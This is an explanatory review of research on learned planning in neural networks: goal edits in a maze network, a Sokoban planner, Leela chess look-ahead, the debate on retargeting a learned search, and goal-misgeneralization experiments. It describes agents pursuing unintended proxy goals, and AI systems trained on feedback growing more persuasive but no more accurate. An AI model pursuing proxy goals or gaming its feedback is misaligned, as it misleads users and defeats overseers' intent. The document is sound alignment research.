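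One way to test whether these channels matter is to replace their values with values from a different maze. In 200 mazes, this changed the most likely move at the fork 40% of the time when the other maze had its cheese somewhere else, and 11% of the time when the cheese was in the same place. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry something besides the cheese's position, since otherwise values from a maze with its cheese in the same place should make no difference.

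A finer measure gave a weaker result. Averaged over all squares in 30 mazes, the mouse's action probabilities changed by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place and 1.26% when it was in a random place. For eleven other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%. Mini and colleagues admit that this effect is smaller than they would expect if the channels only tracked cheese. But most squares in a maze don't involve a choice between destinations, so averaging over all of them may dilute the effect.

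### How far the edits redirected the mouse

The best-known edit changes only one of the layer's 32,768 activations. The researchers set an activation in channel 55, one of the eleven channels, to +5.5 at the point corresponding to a chosen square. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and followed the corridors to that region, so the edit had not damaged its ability to navigate.

The redirection was partial, and Mini and colleagues measured how partial. For each square in a maze, they took the only direct path there and multiplied together the probabilities that the mouse would make each correct move. They then took the root that corrects for length:

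P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

where t is the number of moves. P is roughly the chance of a correct move at each step. A mouse that chose among its five actions at random would score 0.2. The researchers removed the cheese for this test to reduce noise, so the edit had no rival cheese to compete with.

On mazes of 13 by 13 squares, editing channel 55 gave an average score of 0.647. Editing all eleven channels, with a smaller value in each, gave 0.695. On a path of ten moves, a score of 0.647 means only about a 1.3% chance of making no wrong moves, and 0.695 means about 2.6%. The mouse can stray and still arrive, so its chance of arriving is higher, but the edits clearly influence its path without fully controlling it.

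The mouse was easy to steer to squares near the path from its start to the top-right corner, but the score fell as the target moved away from that path or the maze got bigger. The edited network still scored higher than the unedited one at every distance from the path. When the researchers copied in activations from a maze with cheese at the bottom right, the mouse mostly went to the top right anyway. This resembles the version of Program A whose search had learned only the moves it needed for its old goal, although the mouse's competing tendency to go to the top-right corner could also explain it.

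Putting real cheese on a square steered the network there better than any edit did, so the network must also detect cheese through circuits outside the eleven channels. Mini and colleagues call its goal representations redundant, distributed and retargetable. Redundancy and distribution count against a separable goal, because editing one copy leaves others in place. The representations are retargetable only within the limits they measured.

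They also edited the network's activations using a "cheese vector", which is the activations for a maze with cheese minus those for the same maze without it. When they subtracted this vector from the activations in 100 mazes, the mouse became much less likely to go for the cheese. In most of the mazes they examined, the effect was the same as hiding the cheese. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place.

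These results suggest that the cheese channels encode the cheese's location rather than a desire for it. If the vector encoded how strongly the cheese attracts the mouse, adding it should have made the mouse seek cheese more eagerly, but it had no effect. Adding a second record of cheese the network had already detected, however, might well do nothing. The edit to channel 55 can be read the same way, as making the network represent cheese in a new place without changing the rule that sends the mouse to cheese.

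Editing the network's activations to send the mouse to the top-right corner comes closer to changing the goal itself. The researchers altered a maze so that its paths reached higher into the top right, and took the difference in activations between the two versions. Adding this "top-right vector" made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to. Adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects together. The researchers hypothesize that the network tracks a priority for going to the corner and that the vector raises it. If so, the vector can shift the balance between two goals. But it might only signal that there is an open path in the top right, which is a fact about the maze rather than a goal.

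### Whether the maze network searches

The maze study did not show that the network searches. The paper reports no test of whether the network forms, compares or rejects possible routes, and it doesn't claim that the network plans. The earlier blog post about the work, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, has a caption that reads "Locally retargeting the search by modifying a single activation", but the experiments don't support the word "search".

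The mazes would also make search hard to detect. They contain no loops, so only one direct path connects any two squares, and the network never has to choose between two good routes to the same place, as the Sokoban network did in the level with two equally short ones. It only has to choose a destination, and it could follow the corridors by some procedure that never considers an alternative. Researchers can find and partly change what seems to be a goal location in the maze network, but that network may not be a planner. Nobody has found the goal of the Sokoban network, for which there is good evidence of planning.

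### An agent with several objects to collect

*How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, describes a later experiment on a network that has to pursue several objects in turn. The network is smaller, with five convolutional layers, and plays Heist, a maze game from the same family. The agent collects a blue key, a green key and a red key, always in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem.

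The researcher expected to find something like the cheese channels but didn't. In a simple T-shaped maze with a different object at the end each time, the same channels were active for all four objects, though at different levels. The activations over time were almost parallel, with an average correlation of 0.956 in one layer and 0.931 in the next.

If the activation level encodes the object, shifting the level should change which object the agent goes for. The test used a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm. Without any edit, the agent went for the blue key 93% of the time, out of habit, since it could have gone straight to the gem. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer sent it to the green key 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time. The agent still navigated the maze in most runs, though with the largest shifts it more often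 collected nothing.

Although one number redirected the whole agent, the post's explanation doesn't involve a separable goal. During a normal game, regions the agent still has to visit have strongly negative activations, which rise towards zero as it collects each object. Adding a constant makes the activations look like those from later in the game. On this account, the edit changes the network's record of how far the game has got, while the learned order of blue, green, red and gem stays fixed in the weights. This doesn't explain the red key, since subtracting should make the game look earlier, and the post offers only a guess about that.

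Setting activations to zero in three arms of the cross sent the agent to the remaining arm every time. When the objects swapped places, the agent still avoided the zeroed arms. So this edit controls which places attract the agent, not which kinds of object.

The post acknowledges that the constant shifts push the network into states it would not reach in play, and may work by a different mechanism from the one the network normally uses. It is also hard to predict which shift will lead to which object. Zeroing is more reliable evidence because zero is within the normal range. The detailed results come from one game and mostly from one snapshot of the network in training.

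### The Sokoban network's targets

Nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment on the Sokoban planner. In the published work, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the channels that hold routes, the negative values at walls, and some of the kernels. They did not set the entity channels to show a target where there was none to see whether the agent would push a box there.

The experiment that wiped all the channels that hold no routes also wiped the entity channels. The solve rate dropped only a little, but this is weak evidence about the goal because the network could refill the channels from the previous view of the board, where the targets were in the same places.

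The closest thing to a goal edit is in the 2024 study, where Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to read the agent's next target from the network's memory, then changed activations along the directions the probe had found.

| Probe | Accuracy of the probe (F1 score) | Edits that changed behaviour, average | Edits that changed behaviour, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box moves | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
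| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The best-case column counts an edit as a success if at least one of the possible alternatives worked. The next-target edits almost never worked. The probe was also poor at reading the next target, as measured by its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms (100 is perfect). The probe may therefore be why those edits failed.

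A likelier explanation is that the network chooses a target for each box as it plans, just as it chooses between routes. It grows routes from boxes and from targets until they meet, and this determines which box goes to which target. Bush and colleagues show a case where their agent switched the target it planned for one box partway through. A network that works this way doesn't need to store a "next target" for the rest of the planner to follow.

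The target positions are a better candidate for an edit, but changing the entity channels alone probably wouldn't be enough. Those channels help stop routes from running past a target. The kernels that start routes at a target read it directly from the board, which feeds into every layer at every tick. Unless the edit also changed the signal that starts routes, the network would keep building them towards the real target. Even a completely successful edit would only match the cheese result, by showing that the network keeps an editable record of where the targets are.

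Changing the rule would mean changing weights, for example by making the kernels that respond to targets respond to some other kind of square. Weights can be edited without breaking the planner, at least for other purposes. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels that update the network's memory by 1.2, and the network then solved zig-zag levels of up to 25 by 25 squares, having previously failed on any larger than 15 by 15. This strengthened the routes without changing their purpose. With a larger multiplier on a 40 by 40 level, the network sometimes got stuck in a loop and its activations became chaotic.

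The researchers treat the question of a network's goal as unresolved. In the 2024 study, they searched for a separate value for each plan and found none. *Pacing Outside the Box* describes modifying the goals of mesa-optimizers as part of a longer-term programme, and Taufeeque and colleagues' 2026 slides still list determining what a network's "true goal is" as a research objective.

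## Whether learned search would serve other goals

If an engineer found a planner's goal and replaced it, the planner's search would still have to work for the new goal. A route planner's search would, because it accepts any destination on the map. A search that gets its speed from shortcuts suited to one goal might become useless when the goal changes. Tests on Sokoban and chess networks show that learned planning can work in unfamiliar positions and, within limits, on bigger problems. They don't show whether it would work for a different goal, so the arguments on either side are mostly theoretical.

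### General-purpose search

In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth gave the standard account of search that serves many goals. He defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or scores well on the goal. The process doesn't have to solve every possible problem, which would take an impossible amount of computation.

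Wentworth's definition concerns what the process accepts and returns, not the steps in between. A network can therefore search, as the Sokoban network does when it chooses between routes, and still fail the definition because its search serves only one goal.

Wentworth wrote the definition after finding that many people took "search" to mean producing whole plans and throwing away the bad ones. People rarely plan like that. Someone with a full calendar who needs groceries looks for a free slot first, then picks a shop near where they will be, then remembers the frozen food and moves the trip to the end of the day, without ever listing possible trips. Most of the work goes into finding the tightest constraint and solving that part first.

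### Why training might produce it

Wentworth's argument starts from compression. Training is more likely to find a behaviour that needs fewer of a network's weights, because the other weights can vary freely and so more settings produce that behaviour. If the training problems are varied, a few general components need fewer weights than many specialised ones. Hubinger and colleagues gave much the same reason for expecting mesa-optimizers.

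He then adds a reason that training could favour a retargetable search even in a system with a single final goal. Search tends to break a problem into smaller problems of the same kind. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a path-finding program looks for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento and other places on the way. A search that accepts any start and any end can call itself on each of these smaller problems, which a search built only for Seattle can't do.

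Learned search may be hard to reuse for other goals because efficient search relies on heuristics, rules of thumb about where to look first, and these tend to be specialised. Wentworth replies that heuristics usually depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For example, fixing the time slot first is a good rule for a busy person whether they are planning a meeting, a holiday or a trip to the cinema. There are also general methods for producing heuristics. The best understood is *problem relaxation*, in which the planner ignores some constraints, solves the easier problem, and uses the answer to guide search on the full one. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit, and paths that reduce this distance are worth trying first.

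Wentworth's argument assumes a varied environment and a network design that can express a reusable search. A network trained on only one kind of task may meet neither condition.

### The proposal to retarget the search

If trained systems contain such a search, engineers might be able to redirect it toward a goal they choose. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes finding the AI's internal concept of what we want it to aim for, finding its search process, and rewiring the search to aim at that concept. He calls this "Just Retarget the Search".

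The proposal assumes that the AI has developed a general-purpose search and that its internal concepts are close enough to human ones for engineers to express the target in them. Wentworth guesses that "what the user intends" will be easier to express than "human values". He also expects that engineers would have to repeat the retargeting during training, while the search is still forming, so that the system never becomes capable while pursuing the wrong target.

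If retargeting a learned search worked, the inner alignment problem would disappear, because engineers would set the system's objective directly. They would still have to choose the right objective, and Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that he didn't expect the systems we care about to contain a retargetable search. He said the idea that they would is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, and the arguments for it seemed weak to him. Search also takes a lot of computation. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then most of the skill lies in whatever suggested those plans. Suppose a chess program considers only the ten moves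 that look most promising for winning. If someone reverses its final choice to make it lose, it will play the worst of those ten, which is still a good move.

Shah also preferred alignment methods that get some benefit from partial interpretability, which retargeting can't use. In a debate between two AIs, for example, one AI could point to suspicious activity inside the other even if nobody understood the whole system.

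Wentworth answered that search need not be brute force, and gave the example of A\*, a classic path-finding algorithm that uses a heuristic. At each step, A\* looks at the square n with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start to n, and h(n) is the heuristic's estimate of the steps from n to the goal. Shah's objection to this example was that anyone who changes the goal must also change h, and that in a powerful system h would be extremely specialised.

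A small example shows how much this matters. On a grid without walls, the goal is five squares to the right of the start, and h counts the squares still to go. The goal is then moved to five squares left of the start.

| Heuristic used | Squares A\* examines before reaching the new goal |
|---|---|
| Distance to the new goal | 5 |
| None (h = 0) | at least 41 |
| Distance to the old goal | at least 86 |

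With the old heuristic, A\* still finds a shortest path, but it does more than twice the work of a search with no heuristic, because h keeps sending it to the right. In a problem with vastly more possibilities, the extra work could keep it from ever finding a plan.

Wentworth answered that relaxing the problem can supply the heuristic. "Ignore the walls and count the squares" is a procedure that takes the goal as an input, so changing the goal changes h automatically and the search again examines five squares. Both men are right about A\*, but whether a trained network's search would serve other goals depends on whether the network stores the procedure or only the values it produces for the usual goal.

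### The outermost call

Shah then pointed out that they might be picturing different systems. In one design, the whole AI is a search with a single goal built in. Shah saw no reason for gradient descent to make that search general, since it could fill the system with heuristics useful only for that goal. In the other, search is a subroutine, and the rest of the system chooses subgoals and passes them to it.

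Wentworth had meant roughly the subroutine design. This surprised Shah, who didn't think such a system was a mesa-optimizer. Its mesa-objective was unclear, since another part of the system decides what to search for from moment to moment. Shah asked whether engineers would retarget the system by replacing that part with a fixed goal and, if that didn't cripple the AI, why gradient descent wouldn't have already replaced it with a fixed concept of reward.

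Wentworth replied that engineers should change only the "outermost call". In a search that calls itself, this is the call that starts the whole process, while inner calls handle subproblems. If the outermost call asks for a route to Seattle, engineers would replace Seattle with the new destination and let the search set its own intermediate stops.

They disagreed about people too. Wentworth thought that someone who completely understood an adult's brain and could edit it could retarget that person's search, since people already work out how to do the arbitrary tasks we give them. But he conceded that most people act out of habit most of the time, and that a person whose search had one fixed target would pursue it single-mindedly, quite unlike a normal human. Shah expected that retargeting an adult would not be easy.

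By the end, Shah accepted that a trained system could plausibly have the design Wentworth described. He saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail on it, and agreed that his point about efficiency didn't clearly apply. But he expected real systems to be much more closely tuned to their training domains, with search playing a minor role. They still disagreed about how trained systems turn out, which argument alone can't settle.

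Shah's question about the mesa-objective also matters for safety. The subroutine design is the best reason to expect a search that serves many goals, but it gives little reason to expect the system to have a goal of its own. If a user's request sets the goal of the outermost call each time, the search is fully retargetable and the system may have no standing goal.

Another commenter used Stockfish, a very strong chess program, to argue for specialisation. Its search could in principle serve any goal on a chessboard, but its heuristics estimate who is winning. Those heuristics would be no use if the goal were to keep as many pawns as possible, and neither would its table of solved endgames. The commenter expected specialised heuristics to multiply a search's speed, so that a fully general search couldn't compete. Wentworth broadly agreed about the pressure towards specialisation, but replied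 that such specialised systems wouldn't be generally intelligent, and that generally intelligent systems pose most of the extreme risk.

### The Sokoban network on larger boards

The Sokoban network was trained only on 10 by 10 boards with four boxes. Its memory works on a board of any size because it applies the same kernels at every square. The output layer that picks the move, however, only fits the original size, so Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) replaced it with small probes that read the next move from the memory. On medium-difficulty levels, the probes picked the same move as the original layer 77.9% of the time, so the replacement may have caused some of the failures below.

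They then ran the network on a public collection of Sokoban levels:

| Size of level | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within the original limits | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| One side longer than 10 | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 64 of 484 | 13% |

Larger levels are often harder for reasons other than size, so the falling share of levels solved doesn't measure the effect of size alone. But the largest levels the network solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of its training levels. A network that had memorised responses to 10 by 10 boards couldn't solve them.

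The network did poorly on long routes. It failed zig-zag levels larger than 15 by 15, which are simple corridors that get longer as the board grows, however much extra time it had to compute. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute such failures to training on 10 by 10 boards, which only required weights strong enough for short routes.

Scaling up the kernels that update the memory fixed this, but the paper gives two different factors. According to the main text, the network solved a 40 by 40 level with a factor of 1.4. In the appendix, it solved a level of that size with 1.2 and got stuck in a loop with 1.4, so 1.2 looks like the more reliable figure. Multiplying all of the network's weights, or only the kernels of the channels that hold routes, didn't work as well.

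A single multiplier could fix this only if the method of growing routes was already general and its strength was wrong. This gives some support to the idea of a general search, but the network's task in all of these levels was still to push boxes onto targets.

### How much of the Sokoban search depends on its goal

Some of the Sokoban network's machinery looks like the goal-independent kind that Wentworth describes. The kernels that extend a route encode where a push moves a box, and that would not change if the aim were to push boxes somewhere else. Other parts depend on the goal. The network grows routes backward from targets, so a goal without a fixed end point, such as getting every box off its target, would leave half of the search with nowhere to start.

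The network also seems to avoid deadlocks, positions in which a box can never reach a target. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited its activations to change where it pushed a box, the edits seemed to work only if the new direction didn't cause an obvious deadlock. Avoiding deadlocks helps the network solve Sokoban but would hinder any goal that requires a box in a corner. It is the sort of heuristic Shah had in mind, although nobody has shown how firmly it is fixed in the weights.

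The network also shows little sign of the reuse that Wentworth's argument about subproblems predicts. It has to find routes for boxes to targets and for the player to boxes, which are similar path-finding problems. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the player's channels have their own kernels for extending routes, instead of sharing the boxes' kernels. A small convolutional network may have no good way to call one search from several places, so this is weak evidence about larger systems. The network doesn't seem to behave like A\* either, since the extra thinking time it needed on a level didn't correlate with how many positions A\* had to examine there.

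The 2024 study also reports a plan representation that influences behaviour in a ResNet, a network with no memory between moves. Learned plans are therefore not limited to the recurrent design. But the ResNet was trained on the same game with the same goal, so this result does not extend the evidence to other goals.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Researchers have also studied a much larger network, from the leading chess engine Leela Chess Zero, that was not trained for research on planning. The engine combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) removes the tree search and studies the policy network, which takes a position and suggests a move. The policy network has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess without any external search.

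Leela keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could examine what it stored for each one. They started with 900,000 puzzles that have a single winning move and discarded those that a weaker version of the network could solve. They also discarded the ones Leela got wrong, since it might then be looking ahead along a line they didn't know. This left 22,500 puzzles. They counted each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the player's next move after the opponent's reply.

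If the network looks ahead, the square where the third move will land should affect its choice of the first. To test this, the researchers made a second version of each position with a small change, such as an added or removed piece. They chose changes that altered Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network, because this favours differences that only deeper calculation would notice. They then copied Leela's activations on the changed position into its run on the original, one square at a time.

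Copying the third move's landing square in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a 50% probability to 13%. Apart from the changed square and the first move's landing square, the most influential other square in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

Two further experiments show how this information travels. Attention heads are the parts of the network that pass information between squares. In one head, a single number controls how much passes from the third move's landing square back to the first's. Setting that number to zero cut the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces, such as a knight's jumps. Blocking the matching heads from carrying information out of the third move's landing square cut the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles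 tested.

Finally, a probe predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. Together, the experiments are strong evidence that the network uses future moves to choose its current one, at least in hard tactical positions.

The piece-movement heads are a chess example of machinery that depends on the environment and not on the goal, since a knight moves the same way whatever the player is trying to do. But Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares lines, which they call search.

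### Several lines, and a network that overrules its own look-ahead

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined 609 puzzles that had an alternative line of play. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other, as one would expect if it had considered both. The paper also found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, though the probe's accuracy there was low.

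The results are mixed on whether the search is general. The head that carries information back from the third move also matters for the fifth and seventh, so the network reuses some machinery at different depths. But that head matters most when the opponent captures the piece that just moved, and much less in other patterns. In puzzles where the opponent replies on a different square, no single head stood out. Some heads also behave differently when checkmate is near. This variation fits Shah's picture of a system tuned to its domain, since a general search that handled every subproblem the same way should vary less.

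Leela's look-ahead also doesn't always decide its move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the network would make if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the right move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the last. With filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. The same patching, head and probe experiments gave similar patterns on the forgotten puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects, so the look-ahead was working in those puzzles too.

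A preference for safe play in the late layers seems to have overruled it. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the winning line involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. When the researchers adjusted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment led the network to solve 519 that it had previously failed and to fail 129 that it had previously solved.

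The training target doesn't fully explain the network's preference for safe moves in these positions. Leela's policy network learns to imitate the choices of a tree search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of it went to the winning move. They suggest that caution was a sensible rule in the games the network learned from and carried over to positions where it was wrong. They don't know how the network implements the preference, and they measured "safety" with hand-written scores from another chess engine.

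Retargeting a search changes what a system does only where later processing doesn't override the search, a problem Wentworth and Shah didn't discuss. If engineers found Leela's look-ahead and pointed it at a new goal, the late layers would still favour a safe king and could override the new plan, just as they override some winning ones.

### Larger problems, new layouts and new goals

A search can generalize to larger instances of its task, to new layouts of the same size, or to new goals, and these kinds of generality are easy to confuse.

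| Kind of generality | Sokoban network | Leela's policy network |
|---|---|---|
| Larger instances | Partly: some much larger levels, but not long routes without repair | Some look-ahead to the seventh move, on a board of fixed size |
| New layouts | Yes, on levels it never trained on | Yes, on puzzles it most likely never met in training |
| New goals | Not tested | Not tested |

Success on larger instances and new layouts is little evidence that learned search would work for new goals. A program that can find the way home from any street in any city would do well on both, but it might still be unable to find the way to the station.

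The chess studies all measured the network against the winning move, and the Sokoban studies all measured progress towards putting boxes on targets. Sandmann and colleagues changed what Leela gives weight to, making it less cautious, but the goal was still to win. The work on the maze network comes closest to testing new goals, though that network may not search at all. Edits to it sent the mouse to other squares, but they worked less well the further those squares were from its usual path.

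### Making the chess network lose

One way to fill the gap would be to test whether Leela's look-ahead can serve the goal of losing. The test needs care because losing usually takes no planning. Against an opponent who wants to win, a player can just leave the queen where it can be taken. Playing whichever move the network ranks last would not help either. The network's training target reflects how often the tree search visited each move, and bad moves get few visits, so their ranking is a poor guide to which loses most surely.

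In chess problems called selfmates, White has to force Black to deliver checkmate while Black does everything possible to avoid it, so losing takes as much calculation as winning normally does.

Researchers could freeze Leela's weights and train only a small new output layer, too simple to learn look-ahead by itself, on selfmates. For comparison, they would train the same kind of layer on a network with random weights, then test both on types of selfmate that neither had seen. If Leela's version did far better, something in its frozen network would be helping with the new goal.

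To find out whether that something is the search, researchers could repeat the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on the losing line. If the landing square of the line's third move strongly affected the first move, and the same attention head carried the information back, then the look-ahead would be serving the opposite of the original goal. If the activations still held the third move of the best winning line, the look-ahead would be specific to winning, and the new layer would only be using its results. Reading off the preferred move after each layer, as Sandmann and colleagues did, would show whether a losing plan appeared and then gave way to the preference for safety.

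Failure at selfmates would be harder to interpret, because the search might be retargetable through some internal state that a new output layer can't reach. Selfmates also reverse the opponent's aim, so the network would have the wrong goal and also expect the wrong replies. Testing a milder change, such as keeping as many pawns as possible against an ordinary opponent, would help to separate the effect of the new goal from that of the unfamiliar replies. If the network managed that but failed at selfmates, its search would be retargetable to mildly different goals. Even complete success would only establish that the search serves other goals on a chessboard.

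## Whether a planner's goal differs from what training rewarded

A network whose goal only partly matched what training rewarded could do as well as the Sokoban and chess networks did in their tests, then pursue the wrong goal in a new situation. Researchers have trained many networks that fail this way, but those were separate experiments, and nobody had shown that those networks plan.

### A wrong goal, a wrong reward and incompetence

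*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The paper defines this as an agent earning little reward in a new environment because it appears to optimize something other than that reward, even though it still acts capably.

A wrong reward is a different fault from a misgeneralized goal. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI systems trained with feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them but no more accurate. Those systems did what the feedback rewarded, whereas an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores badly by its own training reward once the situation changes. The two faults can occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes.

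It isn't always possible to tell whether a model learned a different goal from the one training rewarded or training rewarded the wrong behavior. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) lists this only as a possible example. OpenAI had told the people who rated answers during training to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this one.

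When Shah and colleagues turned one agent's view of a 3D world upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. To exclude such incompetence, their definition of goal misgeneralization requires that the system could still achieve the intended goal in the new situation, perhaps after a little tuning. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) gives an example of what it calls goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learned to reach a fixed corner and got stuck when the goal or the obstacles moved. By Shah and colleagues' definition, this looks more like incompetence, because a stuck agent isn't pursuing any goal well.

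Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test, which compares two explanations of a route τ. Either the system is an *agent* acting to maximize some reward, or it is a *device* that responds to what it sees by a fixed rule. The system has misgeneralized its goal if its reward is low and, on average,

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

where each side is the probability of the route, averaged over many possible rewards or rules. The researchers tried this on artificial routes in a 20 by 20 grid. For routes that led efficiently to the goal's old position, the probability that an agent had produced them was 0.9999. For aimless wandering it was 0.07. The test uses only behaviour, so a system can pass it without any search or goal representation inside.

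### CoinRun and its companions

In the best-known experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

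The agent still got many coins, because it ran into them. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, and a baseline that only moved or jumped right at random got it in 55.50%. Shah and colleagues repeated the original experiment and found that the agent earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. Randomizing the coin's position in more levels helped further.

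The researchers also tested what the agent had learned in place of "get the coin". Its critic, the output that predicts future reward, gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The policy had learned something like "move right", while the critic had learned something like "reach the wall". Training had produced two different proxies for the reward in one system.

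The other experiments changed what could stand in for the reward. In a maze game, the researchers always put the cheese in the top-right corner, and the trained mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They repeated the training with the cheese anywhere in a region near the corner, and the mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. (The maze network with the cheese channels comes from this series.)

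Another agent, trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. Whether this counts as a failure depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to seek lines or yellow things, and the training reward did not distinguish between the two.

In Keys and Chests, the agent earned reward only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory.

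### Examples outside the original games

Shah and colleagues showed that the same failure occurs in other kinds of learning, and without any deliberate change to the environment. In one grid game, the agent collected apples and could pick up shields against monsters. It trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it usually destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included some monster-free periods, didn't have this problem.

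In another game, an agent earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. Early in training, it was so bad at chopping that getting better always increased its reward. Once it became competent, its own progress created a new situation. It cleared nearly all the trees in most copies of the game, then earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned restraint.

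Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, did something similar without reinforcement learning. It was given ten worked examples in which it had to ask the user for the values of two unknowns before calculating. When it then had to add 6 and 2, it first asked what 6 was. It had learned to ask at least one question before answering.

Most of these examples were constructed deliberately, and Shah and colleagues point out that such examples provide little evidence about how likely the failure is in practice. One exception was an agent, built by another team, that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When Shah and colleagues gave it a partner that always went in the wrong order, it kept following and was penalised repeatedly, although its input included the rewards it had just received. It did much worse than an agent moving at random.

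### How much variety prevents it

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) quantifies when the failure occurs. It calls a level *distinguishing* if pursuing the proxy there can reduce the agent's reward, as when the cheese is away from the corner. Suppose scores on every level range from 0 to 1, and a fraction α of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α.

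Real training rarely finds the best possible policy. If it stops within ε of the best average score, and α ≤ ε, it may still produce the proxy-pursuing agent. For example, if 2% of levels are distinguishing (α = 0.02) and training gets within 0.05 of the best score, an agent that ignores the cheese on every level would score high enough. In experiments, ordinary training failed in two of three games until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the third, 1% was enough.

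Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has most to gain. They measure this by *regret*, the shortfall from the best possible score on a level θ:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Here V is the expected score and π is the agent's policy. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so an algorithm that looks for high regret keeps giving it those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy which nearly minimizes its worst-case regret can't misgeneralize its goal on any mix of the available levels. In their cheese game experiments, every regret-based method they tried worked when only 1% of levels were distinguishing.

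The methods have limits. The most robust version relied on a program that calculated the best possible score on every level, which is rarely available outside small games. A version that estimated the best possible score from the agent's past scores did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. The algorithm could find distinguishing levels only if the original mix contained some or its random edits could create them. The approach also assumes the reward is correct in those unusual levels.

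### Planning and unintended goals, side by side

| | Pursues the intended goal in new situations | Pursues an unintended goal |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of learned planning | Sokoban network on new levels; Leela's chess network in most new puzzles | None found |
| No evidence of planning | CoinRun agent trained with varied coin positions | CoinRun agent trained with the coin at the end; wolf classifier |

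Another case that Shah and colleagues collect is a classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. In its training pictures, only the wolves had snow around them, and it learned to label any picture with snow as a wolf. A classifier takes no future actions, so it can't be planning. The CoinRun agent might plan, but nobody looked for plans inside it, and running to the right doesn't obviously require any. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization.

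The planners in the top row mostly pursue what training rewarded. The Sokoban network ignores the step penalty when it chooses between routes, but this only wastes steps, and the boxes still go to the targets. It probably learned to pursue the targets because boxes and targets were in different places on different training levels, so heading for a fixed place would have earned little reward. Since this depends on how the levels were designed, it gives little evidence about whether planners tend to acquire the right goal.

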